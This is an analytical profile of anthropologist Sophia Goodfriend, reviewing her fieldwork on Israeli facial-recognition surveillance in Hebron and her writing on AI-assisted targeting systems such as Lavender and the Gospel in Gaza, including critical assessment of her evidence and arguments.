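# Sophia Goodfriend, anthropologist of Israeli military surveillance and AI

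## Training, fieldwork and academic posts

Sophia Goodfriend is an American anthropologist and journalist. She studies how the Israeli military uses artificial intelligence to monitor Palestinians and select targets in war, and what it is like to operate these systems or live under them. Since October 2025 she has been a research fellow at Pembroke College, Cambridge. According to the Arab Reform Initiative's *Sophia Goodfriend* page, she also writes for the London Review of Books, Foreign Policy, The Baffler, the Boston Review and +972 Magazine.

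Goodfriend's method is ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods among the people they study, observing them and conducting open-ended interviews. Ethnographers learn how something works in practice and how people understand it, but seldom how often it happens. The method suits her subject because the army and its contractors withhold most of the numbers, though it also limits what she can prove.

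Most of her early research concerns the West Bank, which Israel captured in 1967 and where its army has ruled Palestinians since. Soldiers run checkpoints, search homes and can detain people without trial, and a permit system controls where Palestinians may travel or work. Jewish settlers in the same territory are Israeli citizens and live under Israeli civil law. Palestinians cannot vote for the government whose army collects their data, and Goodfriend (2023) points out in *Algorithmic State Violence* that they also lack basic privacy protections. An engineer who wants to collect images of faces, phone records or location data in bulk meets few legal obstacles there.

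Many of those engineers come out of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, whose veterans often found or join technology firms. Goodfriend read the magazines that circulated among its soldiers and veterans in the early 2000s, now held in an intelligence archive north of Tel Aviv. Military journalists wrote in them with awe about American and British spying capabilities. Generals described rebuilding a passive listening unit as a set of small start-ups for hacking, AI and data analysis, and commanders had begun consulting technology executives on how to do it. Someone who built a classified system at twenty may be working at a civilian company in Tel Aviv at twenty-five, where an anthropologist can ask to meet them.

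### From Tufts to Cambridge

According to Duke University, Goodfriend took a BA in American studies at Tufts University and an MA in social sciences at the University of Chicago. She then started a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Duke. Her adviser was Rebecca Stein, who had written a book about cameras and Israeli state violence, and whose ideas appear at several points in Goodfriend's work. In 2021, Goodfriend published an article in Visual Anthropology Review about using Google Maps to get around Hebron, the divided West Bank city that later became her main case. She received her PhD in 2024.

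Goodfriend then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Middle East Initiative, a programme of the Harvard Kennedy School's Belfer Center, most likely starting in autumn 2024. In October 2023, the interview programme This Is Hell introduced her on its *Sophia Goodfriend* page as a doctoral candidate living in Jerusalem. The Belfer Center's *Middle East Initiative Annual Report 2024* (2024) does not list her among the research fellows for 2022–23 or 2023–24. The Belfer Center (2024) welcomed a new cohort in September 2024, and she was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard by June 2025, when Pembroke College announced her next job.

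That next job is the Harry Frank Guggenheim Research Fellowship, a three-year award for work on the causes, forms and control of violence. Pembroke selects the fellow, and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, an American funder, pays for the post. Goodfriend is the fourth person to hold it since 2011, according to the foundation's *Sophia Goodfriend Named 2025 Harry Frank Guggenheim Research Fellow at Pembroke College* (2025). Candidates have a better chance if they can show that their findings might matter for policy, and the fellow may organise a conference at Cambridge with policy in mind. The term runs to 2028, according to the foundation's *HFG Pembroke College Research Fellow* page.

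She remains affiliated with Harvard as a non-resident fellow of the Middle East Initiative, a position the Belfer Center lists alongside her Cambridge post. Some profiles are out of date; her London Review of Books page still lists her as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard.

### A project that changed under her

Goodfriend's research initially focused on surveillance rather than war. The Palestinian American Research Center (PARC) supported her project "BioJerusalem: Engineering and Contesting Surveillance Regimes in Jerusalem". During her doctoral years, Duke University described her fieldwork among technology workers, policy-makers, entrepreneurs, digital rights advocates and communities under surveillance. Its main concern was biometric monitoring, which identifies people by their bodies, usually by the face or fingerprints. Duke's description did not mention weapons, but her finished dissertation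 is subtitled "Automating Warfare in Israel and Palestine".

Goodfriend reports twenty-four months of fieldwork in her 2023 article, divided between Tel Aviv, Jerusalem, Hebron and Ramallah, but three years of ethnographic research in the abstract of her dissertation, *Algorithmic Dispossession* (2024). She does not reconcile the figures. The simplest explanation is that she continued her research, since the article came out in August 2023 and she was still in Jerusalem when the Gaza war began that October. At least two years of the fieldwork predate the war. Her account of surveillance in the West Bank rests on long residence, whereas her later writing about targeting in Gaza draws on interviews with intelligence veterans and on reporting.

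The groups she named in describing her research also changed slightly. In 2023 she listed Palestinian digital rights advocates, civilians under intensive surveillance, Israeli intelligence veterans and Israeli technology workers. In 2024 she listed the veterans, Palestinian "advocates and influencers", and ordinary civilians, but not the technology workers. Many of those workers had served in intelligence units, so she may have counted them among the veterans.

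### Algorithmic dispossession

Duke embargoed the full text of the dissertation for twenty months, until 8 September 2026. Before then, most readers knew its argument from the abstract and the articles Goodfriend had published from the same fieldwork.

Goodfriend uses the term "algorithmic dispossession" for the way the data economy and the taking of Palestinian land, homes and privacy reinforce each other and entrench war. Her account starts in the early 2000s, during the Second Intifada (the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005), when Israel was expanding its surveillance of Palestinians as the prospect of a peace agreement faded. Biometric identity cards are an early example. According to Goodfriend, the Israeli interior ministry introduced them in 1999, promising to speed Palestinian labourers through the crossing from Gaza, and by 2004 every Palestinian worker in Gaza and the West Bank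 carried one.

Goodfriend argues that the more the Israeli army automated, the further it reached into "the most intimate domains of Palestinians' lives". Officers presented automation as a way of leaving most people alone, since a camera or a database could pick out the dangerous few. But algorithms need data, and soldiers had to collect it. They stopped people in the street to photograph them and walked through living rooms to service cameras on the roof. New technology then drove up arrests, displacement and deaths.

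Goodfriend's argument about Israelis is more unusual than her argument about Palestinians. She contends that the economic value placed on developing algorithms detached soldiers, and military strategy generally, from the aim of reducing bloodshed. Her abstract describes the mechanism only briefly, but one can imagine how it works. A conscript who learns to build a system for sorting suspects has a skill that a start-up will pay for, whether or not the system makes anyone safer. An officer who retires into the security business has a product to sell. Neither has much reason to ask whether the technology worked. War continues, with great harm to both peoples, and it produces more data and more demand for automation, which is why she calls the relationship between war and automation "iterative".

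Ethnography supports some of these claims better than others. It supports the claim about intimacy well, because a woman who says she keeps her headscarf on at home in case soldiers come in is describing exactly what the claim is about. The claim about arrests and deaths is harder to support. Arrests also rise when a government orders more raids or when attacks on Israelis increase, and interviews cannot separate the effect of a database from the effect of the policy that introduced it. Separating them would require figures from before and after the army introduced a system, or from places that got it late, and the army does not release these. On the claim about strategy, veterans can describe what their work did for their careers and how they thought about it, but they would mostly have to guess whether the same incentives shaped decisions at the top.

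Goodfriend built on two earlier ideas. The sociologist Shoshana Zuboff had described "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit by harvesting their users' data. The anthropologist Darren Byler, writing about the Uyghurs in northwest China, had described "terror capitalism", in which companies and police extract data from a minority that civil rights do not protect. Byler thought economic incentives were the main cause. In 2023 Goodfriend disagreed, at least for Hebron, arguing that the political aim of controlling territory and keeping a Jewish majority came first and the business followed. She conceded that the costs of military rule make any net economic gain to Israeli society "tenuous at best"; the gains go to a class of entrepreneurs.

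A year later, economic value is much more important to the argument in the dissertation's abstract, where it separates the army from the goal of less bloodshed. The two positions are compatible, since a state can hold territory for political reasons while its soldiers and contractors, for their own reasons, lose interest in whether the methods reduce violence. But the positions differ on what would change if the money disappeared. The 2023 view implies that the army would go on ruling the West Bank much as before, with older equipment, while the 2024 view implies that at least one of the pressures that keep the war going would ease.

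### Who talked to her, and on what terms

Anthropologists call research on generals, executives and officials "studying up", and its usual difficulty is that powerful people can refuse to take part. Goodfriend introduced herself by email, in Hebrew, as a Jewish American researcher. This got her access to military veterans, archives and technology firms that, she writes, most Palestinian researchers could never have reached. She describes her access as "enabled and foreclosed by the ethnonationalist logic of Israel's occupation".

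The second half of that phrase refers to a limit on her interviews. High-ranking officers would talk only as long as her questions respected what Stein calls a public secret, in which everyone involved knows about the violence of military rule but speaks instead of innovation and humanitarian care. One retired general who had gone into the biometrics business met her at his home in February 2022 and gladly explained the merits of his field. When she pressed him for specific examples of how biometric surveillance had helped Israeli security, he went back to generalities about catching suspicious people and leaving others in peace.

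Goodfriend uses interviews of this kind to show how the military justifies its technology and how former officers sell it abroad, and they are good evidence for both. They are weak evidence of how the technology performs, because an officer who will not discuss what happens at a checkpoint will not discuss error rates either. Her claims about what the systems do have to come from former soldiers' testimony, other journalists' reporting and the people under surveillance.

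Goodfriend relied on activists for access to Palestinian interviewees. Throughout the fieldwork she worked with a local digital rights organisation. This was almost certainly 7amleh, a Palestinian group that campaigns on surveillance and online censorship, whose staff she thanks in the article. A colleague from the organisation travelled with her to Hebron, where a well-known activist introduced her to at least one of the residents whose accounts she uses. People met this way are likely to object to surveillance already and to be used to saying so, so the article cannot establish how widely other residents share their fears. Their accounts may still be accurate, and any resident can see a camera pointing at the front door. Outsiders cannot follow up with most of the interviewees, because Goodfriend gives all but two of them pseudonyms.

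Goodfriend is openly critical of Israeli policy. In her academic work, she calls it settler colonialism and describes the surveillance of Hebron as state-sponsored terror. Much of her journalism appears in +972 Magazine, an independent online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, which asks readers for money to help "expose and resist injustice in Israel-Palestine". Readers who reject that framing can mostly separate her observations from her vocabulary, because who entered a home, how often, and what they did when nobody was there are matters of fact.

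Her funders are politically varied. The Fulbright–Hays programme and the National Science Foundation, both funded by the US government, supported her doctoral research, as did PARC and Duke's Center for Jewish Studies. Duke University's *Rebecca L. Stein* page lists a National Science Foundation award for doctoral research on "Security Versus Privacy in the Monitoring of People in Urban Areas" from 2021 to 2023. The page does not name the student, but the dates and subject fit Goodfriend.

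### The books

Goodfriend is working on two books based on her fieldwork in Israel and Palestine. One is an academic monograph on how algorithmic surveillance and weapons are changing what it means to wage war and to live with it, a description close to that of her dissertation. She told the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation in 2025 that she meant to use the Cambridge fellowship to finish the monograph. Less information is available about the second book. The Belfer Center describes both as "human-centered accounts" of technology and military conflict in the region, but gives no titles, publishers or dates. An undated biographical note from the Foundation for Middle East Peace also says she is still completing the two manuscripts.

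## Facial recognition in Hebron: her research of 2021 to 2023

Hebron has been divided since an agreement in 1997. The Palestinian Authority runs one part, and the Israeli army controls the other, known as H2, which includes the Old City. About 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live in H2, according to Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023). Only the Palestinians have to use its checkpoints.

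Goodfriend's first article on the city, *A Street View of Occupation Getting Around Hebron on Google Maps* (2021), followed a Palestinian user named Wesam, who uploaded his own street-level photographs of a city that Google's maps otherwise left out. His routes go through army checkpoints, past market stalls under barbed wire that catches the stones settlers throw, and down back roads that avoid the segregated streets. She argued that the platform let him show outsiders what the occupation looks like, although Israeli restrictions limited what he could photograph.

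Her next pieces were about the army's use of cameras. In autumn 2021 she wrote a report for 7amleh on digital surveillance in Jerusalem. In February 2022 Foreign Policy published her "How the Occupation Fuels Tel Aviv's Booming AI Sector", which covered the army's "smart city" network in Hebron and, as the title suggests, linked such surveillance to the growth of Israeli AI firms. Amnesty International cites both. She developed the argument at length in "Algorithmic State Violence", which the International Journal of Middle East Studies published in August 2023.

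### What happens when a soldier scans a face

The article is about Blue Wolf, a mobile application that Israeli soldiers use to identify Palestinians in the West Bank. Before the army had it, soldiers checked identities by radio or telephone. A lieutenant in the Civil Administration, the military body that handles permits, described the procedure in 2021 to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of Israeli veterans who oppose the occupation and collect soldiers' testimony. The soldier called the company's operations room, which asked the brigade, which asked the district coordination office. An answer took twenty minutes to half an hour, and the Palestinian waited under guard. With Blue Wolf, the soldier scans the person's smartcard barcode with a phone, or the person's face if there is no smartcard.

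The phone then shows a colour. According to former soldiers' accounts published by The Washington Post (2021), green means the person may go, yellow means the soldier should detain them, and red means the soldier should arrest them at once. In Goodfriend's description, yellow instead means a delay and red means detention.

The information comes from a larger database called Wolf Pack. A former soldier familiar with it told The Washington Post that it had a profile of virtually every Palestinian in the West Bank, with photographs, family history, education and a security rating. The former soldier said that soldiers could open it only on desktop computers in secure places. Blue Wolf gives them a reduced version, and accounts differ on what it shows. Goodfriend lists addresses, employment records and permits. The lieutenant whose testimony she cites for the procedure said that a soldier sees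 only whether someone has permits or restrictions. The lieutenant was describing Gush Etzion Junction, north of Hebron, while Goodfriend applies the account to streets in the Old City. The procedure was probably much the same in both places.

The only clearly algorithmic part of this process is the face matching, in which software compares a face with stored photographs. According to the lieutenant, the restrictions attached to a match come from the Shin Bet (Israel's internal security service), the police or the army's operations branch, and the soldier gets no explanation for them. The army has not said how it sets the colours. A person could therefore be wrongly marked red because the software mistook them for someone else or because an agency had listed them for a bad reason, and better face recognition would fix only the first error.

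Issa Amro, a Hebron activist who cofounded the group Youth Against Settlements, told Goodfriend that soldiers had held a thirteen-year-old girl for five hours after Blue Wolf identified her as a threat on her way home from school. Amro blamed the system, though it is unclear from his account what kind of error occurred. He also feared that a soldier might one day shoot him because of a red rating.

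### Ten faces, twenty matches, fifty names

The army sent soldiers out to take the photographs the app needed to recognise people by face. A first sergeant who served in Hebron in 2020 told Breaking the Silence that the order was to "collect ten faces". The sergeant would say good morning, ask for an identity card, photograph it and then photograph its owner. Nobody refused, and the sergeant assumed people understood that they "can't say no".

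This sergeant photographed young men but not the shop worker or the old woman on her doorstep. Other soldiers were less selective. One told The Washington Post that children tended to pose while older women often resisted, and that forcing people to be photographed had been traumatic for him. Another veteran, whom Goodfriend quotes, said that if someone refused, an assertive squad commander would take the picture anyway.

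Officers turned the work into a contest. One veteran in Goodfriend's article remembered a commander asking for at least twenty matches before a shift. The Washington Post reported that units across the West Bank competed for prizes such as a night off, and that one unit had to take at least 1,500 photographs a week. By March 2022, commanders were also telling soldiers to log at least 50 Palestinians per shift or stay on duty until they had, according to Haaretz's *Israeli soldiers not allowed off shifts until they enter 50 Palestinian names*.

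Goodfriend combines the last two figures incorrectly. She writes that 1,500 a week means at least fifty per soldier per shift. But at that rate, 1,500 photographs would take 30 shifts. If each shift lasted eight hours, like many of the missions in the Post's report, one soldier would need 240 hours, more than the 168 in a week. The Post reported the weekly figure for a unit, and ten soldiers working three shifts each would reach it. The figures also come from different periods, the weekly one from Hebron in 2020 and the per-shift one from the West Bank in early 2022. The correction makes little difference to her main point, which is that soldiers were stopping people they had no reason to suspect and that, as one of them put it, "the point was to take photos".

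A group of combat soldiers complained to their commanders about the 50-name quota, and one told Haaretz that meeting it had become their main mission, at the expense of protecting the public. The commanders repeated the order. Soldiers attributed the quota to a competition within Central Command, which is responsible for the West Bank, and said their commanders wanted to impress its senior officers. This is good evidence for Goodfriend's later argument, in her dissertation, that building algorithms drew soldiers away from the aim of reducing bloodshed. But these officers were competing for standing in the army, whereas she stresses the economic value of the technology in her explanation.

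Goodfriend also argues that the soldiers were working for industry. She compares them to "data janitors", the low-paid workers who compile and sort data for technology firms, and says they provided free labour to companies under contract to Israeli intelligence. Adding a photograph to a database lets the army recognise that person later. Photographs can also be used in bulk to train the software to tell faces apart, but a company profits from this only if it gets the images or the improved software. None of the soldiers she quotes mentions a company. The sergeant thought the purpose was control, and found the photographs most useful before arrests, when troops needed to know what their target looked like. Amnesty International could not say with certainty which companies supplied the facial recognition tools. Photographs of Palestinians may well have improved commercial products, but Goodfriend's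 article does not document this, and much of her economic argument depends on it.

### The "frictionless" occupation

Israeli officers promised that the new technology would make military rule "frictionless", with fewer soldiers in the streets and less contact between them and Palestinians. Politicians spoke of "shrinking the conflict", an idea associated with the philosopher Micah Goodman, who proposed easing Palestinians' movement and economic life under military rule instead of seeking a lasting peace agreement.

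Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of Israel's separation wall, met Goodfriend at his home in February 2022 and explained the reasoning behind the promise. He now markets police body cameras with facial recognition, in partnership with the start-up Corsight AI. He said that during the second intifada, the army thought any single man from seventeen to twenty-five might be a terrorist, especially if he came from a refugee camp. Soldiers searched and questioned these men but still missed attackers who did not fit the profile. Biometrics, he said, would "find the right people, and leave everyone else alone".

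Part of this is convincing. A soldier who can check a name quickly has less reason to keep a stranger waiting. The lieutenant who described the old radio check gave Breaking the Silence an example that Goodfriend leaves out. A Palestinian was walking from a supermarket at Gush Etzion Junction to meet a lift, soon after several attempted stabbings there. A platoon commander without Blue Wolf aimed a weapon at him and kept it on him while waiting for confirmation that he could pass. The app would have shortened the wait. But recognising a face only establishes who someone is, which helps with people the security services already want. An attacker with no record, the kind Tirza said had slipped through, would presumably come up green.

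The residents Goodfriend interviewed in the winter of 2021–22 said contact with soldiers had increased. Samira, a mother of six, had two army cameras on her roof, installed in early 2021. The cameras needed attention after power cuts and bad weather, and soldiers could reach them only through her living room. They came without warning, and once, when nobody was home, they broke the door off its hinges. Goodfriend asked whether soldiers had entered her home before the cameras were installed. "Of course they did," Samira said, "but only every so often." Her son complained to COGAT, the defence ministry unit that oversees the Civil Administration, and officials told him the visits were necessary.

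Amahl, who lived a few hundred metres away, had no camera on her own house. Soldiers had cut down the oak that screened her patio and put up a camera on a post facing her front door. Her son hung a tarpaulin to block the view, but the army took it down the next day. She felt watched even in her bedroom, partly because neighbours had heard that the cameras could see through walls. She also worried that soldiers would stop and photograph her children on their way home from school. Amahl also described intrusions in the earlier period. Soldiers had searched her house at night to map its rooms, and had once shut the family out for hours to watch the neighbours from it.

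Another resident, Yaser Abu Markhyah, told The Washington Post similar things. His six-year-old daughter dropped a teaspoon from the roof deck into an apparently empty street, and soldiers soon came to say he would be cited for stone-throwing. Relatives from less closely watched neighbourhoods had stopped visiting.

Most of these complaints are about fixed cameras, not the phone app. Goodfriend treats the cameras as part of the Blue Wolf programme and often uses the name for the whole apparatus. The Post describes an app, face-scanning cameras at checkpoints and a wider camera network called Hebron Smart City. The distinction affects conclusions about friction. A fixed camera could in principle replace a patrol, though Samira's needed regular visits. The app makes each check quicker, but it also lets soldiers check many more people easily. If a check took one minute instead of 25, soldiers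 could make 25 times as many before Palestinians as a group lost more time than they used to, so by that measure the army might be right. But time is a poor measure for someone soldiers would not have stopped without a quota.

The 50-name order came about two and a half years after the army began using Blue Wolf, which suggests that the quotas were not just a temporary measure to build the system. A former soldier had told the Post in 2021 that the big push for photographs had slowed in recent months. The army did not answer the criticism in detail. It told the Post that its routine operations were part of the fight against terrorism and of efforts to improve Palestinians' quality of life, and would not discuss its capabilities.

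Goodfriend's article draws on four interviews, with Tirza, Amro, Samira and Amahl, and on testimonies that Breaking the Silence had already published. Samira's account is enough to show that a rooftop camera can bring soldiers through a living room, and what that is like. The four interviews cannot show how many houses have such cameras, how often soldiers visit, or how many people the app has wrongly flagged. Nor do they show that surveillance is driving people out, which would be dispossession in the plainest sense. Neither Samira nor Amahl said it would make her leave. Amro pointed out empty houses on his block to the Post and said that families had moved because of restrictions and surveillance, but the restrictions alone might have been enough to make them move.

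The sources also overlap. Amro worked with Breaking the Silence and the Post to publicise Blue Wolf, and then introduced Goodfriend to Samira. The Post interviewed two former soldiers and took the other accounts from Breaking the Silence. The soldiers Haaretz cited, who had only recently deployed, seem to be a separate group. The system clearly exists, since the army advertised for recruits to a Blue Wolf platoon in an online brochure in June 2021.

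### Profit, politics and the laboratory

In March 2022 Goodfriend went to ISDEF, Israel's largest arms fair, at a convention centre in Tel Aviv. Exhibitors showed facial recognition cameras, drones, spyware and robotic dogs. They included Oosto, which had fitted cameras at major West Bank checkpoints, and Tirza's partner Corsight AI, which offered "smart-policing solutions". Exhibitors pitched their products for faster airport screening and catching human traffickers, and nobody mentioned Hebron. She found similar civilian language on LinkedIn, where intelligence veterans describe their military work as "product management" or "user-experience".

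She explains this with another of Darren Byler's ideas, that algorithmic systems are "conversion devices". They take details of people's lives, strip away their context, and turn them into something a company can sell. Under Zuboff's surveillance capitalism, companies use the data to target advertising or improve a consumer product, whereas under Byler's terror capitalism they use it to make products for monitoring people whom the authorities see as threats.

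Goodfriend disagrees with Byler about whether profit or politics came first. Her best argument for politics is that the army had ruled the West Bank for more than thirty years before Israel introduced biometric cards in 1999, so the data economy cannot explain why the army was there. Her other argument, based on the cost of military rule to Israeli society, is weaker, because a policy can lose money for a country and still enrich the firms that supply it, and those firms will want it to continue.

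Many scholars describe the relationship between the army and the industry through the claim that Israel develops and tests security technology on Palestinians and then sells it abroad. Critics call this the laboratory thesis. Rhys Machold objected to it in the journal Political Geography in 2018. In Goodfriend's account of his argument, even hostile writers repeat the industry's marketing when they present Israeli surveillance as exceptional. Machold calls security solutions a "fetish", meaning that buyers value them for something other than their usefulness. Goodfriend accepts the objection and presents Israel as one case of a wider trend. In the early 2000s, American intelligence agencies were already reorganising themselves on the model of technology firms, and Israeli officers were copying them.

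She still accepts part of the laboratory thesis. She writes that the army and private firms prototyped most of Hebron's system together and that conscripts refined it on Palestinians. Her position is consistent if we distinguish the claim that firms test products in the West Bank from the claim that the products work. Machold's warning applies mainly to the second claim.

Goodfriend cites the violence of 2022 as evidence that the technology did not deliver security. Surveillance did not prevent a series of attacks inside Israel that spring, and the army responded with raids across the West Bank. By the end of the year, Israeli forces had killed 167 Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and Palestinian attackers had killed 29 Israelis. These deaths count against any promise that biometrics would bring calm, but they do not show that surveillance caused the violence or had no effect,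 because nobody knows how many attacks would have happened without it. Goodfriend writes that the bloodshed came "only a few months after Blue Wolf was implemented", but by her own dating the army launched the app in October 2020, about a year and a half earlier.

### Whether she repeats the army's claims

Shir Hever, who writes on the economics of the occupation, made a version of Machold's objection against Goodfriend herself in *How AI can be used to legitimize Israeli Apartheid*, an opinion piece that Mondoweiss published in July 2023 and Truthout also ran. Hever says that Goodfriend warned in +972 Magazine about the Israeli military's use of AI when "her only source for this claim is the Israeli military itself". In Hever's view, Israel exaggerates its AI to sell weapons, and critics who believe the exaggeration help it do so. Hever gives the example of Legion-X, a drone swarm made by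 the arms company Elbit, and says it has fewer AI features than a self-driving car.

Hever doesn't give the title or date of the +972 article, so his charge about Goodfriend's sources is hard to check. The general worry is reasonable, because an army that keeps its error rates secret can claim any level of performance. But Hever relies on the same kind of source later in the piece, when he treats an announcement by Ronen Bar, then head of the Shin Bet, as proof that Israel was already using AI to make autonomous decisions about people online.

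"Algorithmic State Violence" came out a month after the criticism, which mostly does not apply to it. Goodfriend quotes the generals to show how they justify the system, and contrasts their claims with what residents and soldiers say. Her account of fear in Hebron holds whether or not the technology works, since Amahl was afraid of a rumour. The one lapse is near the end of the journal article, where she says without citing a source that the army bombarded Jenin refugee camp in 2023 with "AI-powered attack drones". Hever would ask what the AI did in those drones, if anything.

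### Red Wolf

By the time the article appeared, attention had moved to Red Wolf, a related system that works at checkpoints without a soldier holding up a phone. A camera scans the face of each Palestinian who comes through, and the software compares it with databases that contain only Palestinians, adding any face not already there. Amnesty International reports that a person with no entry in the databases cannot pass. Checkpoint 56, on Hebron's Shuhada Street, had at least 24 cameras and other sensors when Amnesty's researchers visited in May 2022.

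Residents told Amnesty that they first encountered Red Wolf in 2022, but the sergeant who collected faces in Hebron in 2020 already compared Blue Wolf to it. Red Wolf may therefore have operated alongside Blue Wolf rather than replaced it. Amnesty did not approach Israeli officials during its research. It wrote to the government two weeks before publication but received no reply. A reservist who had operated Red Wolf also described it in an interview that Breaking the Silence released in the same month and the New Israel Fund published in translation.

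These accounts all predate the Gaza war. They show that by 2023 the army was enrolling Palestinians automatically as well as by hand, but not whether it still used Blue Wolf or Red Wolf in the same way in 2025 and 2026.

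## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: her account since October 2023

In a London Review of Books blog post in July 2023, three months before the Gaza war, Goodfriend compared the Israeli army's claims about AI with the effects of its operations. She wrote about a raid on Jenin that killed twelve Palestinians and displaced three thousand in just over 48 hours. The army was calling itself an "artificial intelligence superpower" and promising that automated weapons would make war more precise. On 7 October, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostage, and Israel began bombing Gaza.

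Later that month she discussed her Baffler article "Blunt Force", subtitled "'Precision' warfare does not exist", on This Is Hell!. She argued that air strikes on a civilian area always cause immense damage, to homes as well as people. This applies whether a person or a machine picked the target. Over the next six months, it became much clearer how the army was picking its targets.

### Lavender and the Gospel

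Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who writes for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, first reported on Lavender on 3 April 2024. He had already reported on a companion system, Habsora ("the Gospel"). Both are decision support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. They are used near the start of the kill chain, the military steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

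The Gospel recommends places to strike. According to a Washington Post investigation, it consists of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for tunnels, rockets and other targets. One looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide where it had dug to bury rockets. An analyst checks each recommendation, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a "target bank". Abraham's sources said most of the suggested targets were private homes.

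Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how well they matched, according to Fortune (2024). Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers raised the score. The list of potential targets reached 37,000 names at one point. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted soldiers when a listed person came home.

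One officer told Abraham that people spent about "20 seconds" on each name, enough to check that the target was male (Longreads, 2024). Officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be 3,700 people on a list of 37,000. That error rate depends on who counts as a militant, and Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers.

Goodfriend's own interviews add some detail about Lavender's origins. In a July 2026 essay for The New York Review of Books, which the blog Your Democracy partly reposted, she describes an older algorithm that scored Palestinians from one to ten on how likely they were to carry out a "lone wolf" attack. An intelligence officer who trained conscripts in the late 2010s told her, "You basically wanted to pick the top 10,000 out of the entire population." Such a ranking always produces a top 10,000, however many of those people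 are dangerous, so someone has to choose a cutoff. Abraham reported that generals ordered soldiers to lower the thresholds after 7 October.

The army responds that people make the decisions. It said +972 had exaggerated the role of both systems, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians*. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, and the army said the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Abraham also reports that an officer approved each target, so the dispute is about what the approval involved. The Post's sources said vetting took from three minutes to five hours, and practice probably varied between units and over time.

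The claim about civilian harm could be true of a single strike. The army uses drone footage and phone signals to estimate how many civilians are in an area, and software may count them better than an analyst. But total civilian deaths can still rise if the army strikes far more often and accepts more deaths each time.

### Who made the decisions

Three weeks after Abraham's article, Goodfriend published *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (2024) in +972. The lawyers and military AI experts she consulted said the destruction resulted from "concerted human decisions", and that technology companies might share the blame with Israel's leaders. Commentators abroad had instead imagined weapons escaping human control.

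The reporting since then mostly supports them. The Post found that before the war, soldiers needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began, and some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any corroboration. A former legal adviser to the army said that in 2014 it would accept one civilian death for a high-level militant. In this war, according to Breaking the Silence, it accepted about 15 for a low-level one. People made these changes, not an algorithm. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says the threshold for a strike is arguably where human involvement matters most, because a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

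The 20-second check also looks more like a choice than a necessity, because a shortage of staff does not seem enough to explain it. About 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock early in the war, according to the Post. If only a third of them had spent eight hours a day checking names, they could have given 20 minutes to each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list in about 16 days, though some may have lacked the training or had other work.

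In *Killing at Scale* (2025), Goodfriend gives a political explanation for the choice. She starts with Elor Azaria, a soldier who in 2016 killed a Palestinian assailant lying immobilised in Hebron. When the army tried him, tens of thousands of Israelis protested that the army was weak. She argues that commanders responded to an increasingly right-wing public by promising a more lethal army, and that AI let them promise centrists a precise one as well. She also cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that on 9 October 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu asked the military's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, why the air force had struck only 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. Halevi said the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I'm not interested in targets." A reservist who served in intelligence in those months told Goodfriend that the army wanted to drop as many bombs as it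 could, "so they let the machines do it".

This explains well why the army wanted the software. It is less persuasive on how much the long drift to the right contributed to the bombing, since a more centrist government might also have bombed heavily after the 7 October attack.

*Kill Lists*, published in the London Review of Books in October 2024, begins with the thousands of pagers that exploded in the hands of Hizbullah members across Lebanon and Syria. Goodfriend saw the operation as a message that Israel was an omnipotent security state. Sabotaging a pager takes explosives and access to a supply chain, so the example also shows that her subject is wider than AI.

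Anthony King interviewed people in defence, government and industry in three countries for a book on AI and war. He argues that AI augments war more than it automates it, and that the important change is organisational, as technology firms move inside military operations. Even when commanders defer to software, he writes, "that is a collective human choice". In a review of the book, Amer Alnajar objects that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight, and that at high speed people only ratify what the algorithm has selected. Goodfriend prefers the word "automation", but she agrees with King about who is responsible. She goes further than he does on how the work affects the people still involved.

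By 2026 Goodfriend had argued, in a conference paper and on a panel, that "AI" is a loose name for many tools that automate tasks people used to do. In targeting, she argued, these tools put search boxes and machine-translated transcripts between analysts and the people they help to kill. This lets the army strike faster and on a larger scale, while soldiers lose skills and the habit of moral judgment. In her view, politicians and commanders still choose the policy and are responsible for it.

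The last two steps seem to conflict, since someone whose judgment has eroded is less obviously to blame. On the panel, Goodfriend drew on the historian David Noble to describe automation as a managerial tool that takes discretion from workers and gives it to a smaller group above them. This suggests a way to reconcile the two steps, because commanders would gain the control that analysts lose and the responsibility that comes with it.

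### Search boxes and moral judgment

Her best evidence for the distancing effect is an interview with "Isaac", an intelligence reservist she met in a West Jerusalem café in late May 2024. She describes it in *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools* (2024), an essay for Document Journal. Isaac had spent the first months of the war at an intelligence base, where the army encouraged him to use algorithm-generated lists. He said the targeting software felt like any other search engine. You typed in a name and scrolled through the results, "like looking up a friend on social media". Some databases had nicknames such as "Google Gaza" and "Facebook for Palestinians".

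Goodfriend attributes the resemblance to the civilian firms that supply the army. In an extract from The Baffler's *Deadly Slop* (2025), she calls conflict zones "ideal innovation labs", where companies also collect and refine data from death and destruction. If so, war improves the tools that make war easier to wage, the loop her dissertation describes.

Her 2026 paper for the European Association of Social Anthropologists, *Israel, AI, and the Military*, draws on interviews with intelligence veterans. She argues that working through search queries and translated transcripts "corrodes soldiers' capacities for ethical decision-making". This goes beyond the remarks she quotes from Isaac. He said the software was familiar, but not that it changed what he was willing to do or that he would have hesitated over a paper file.

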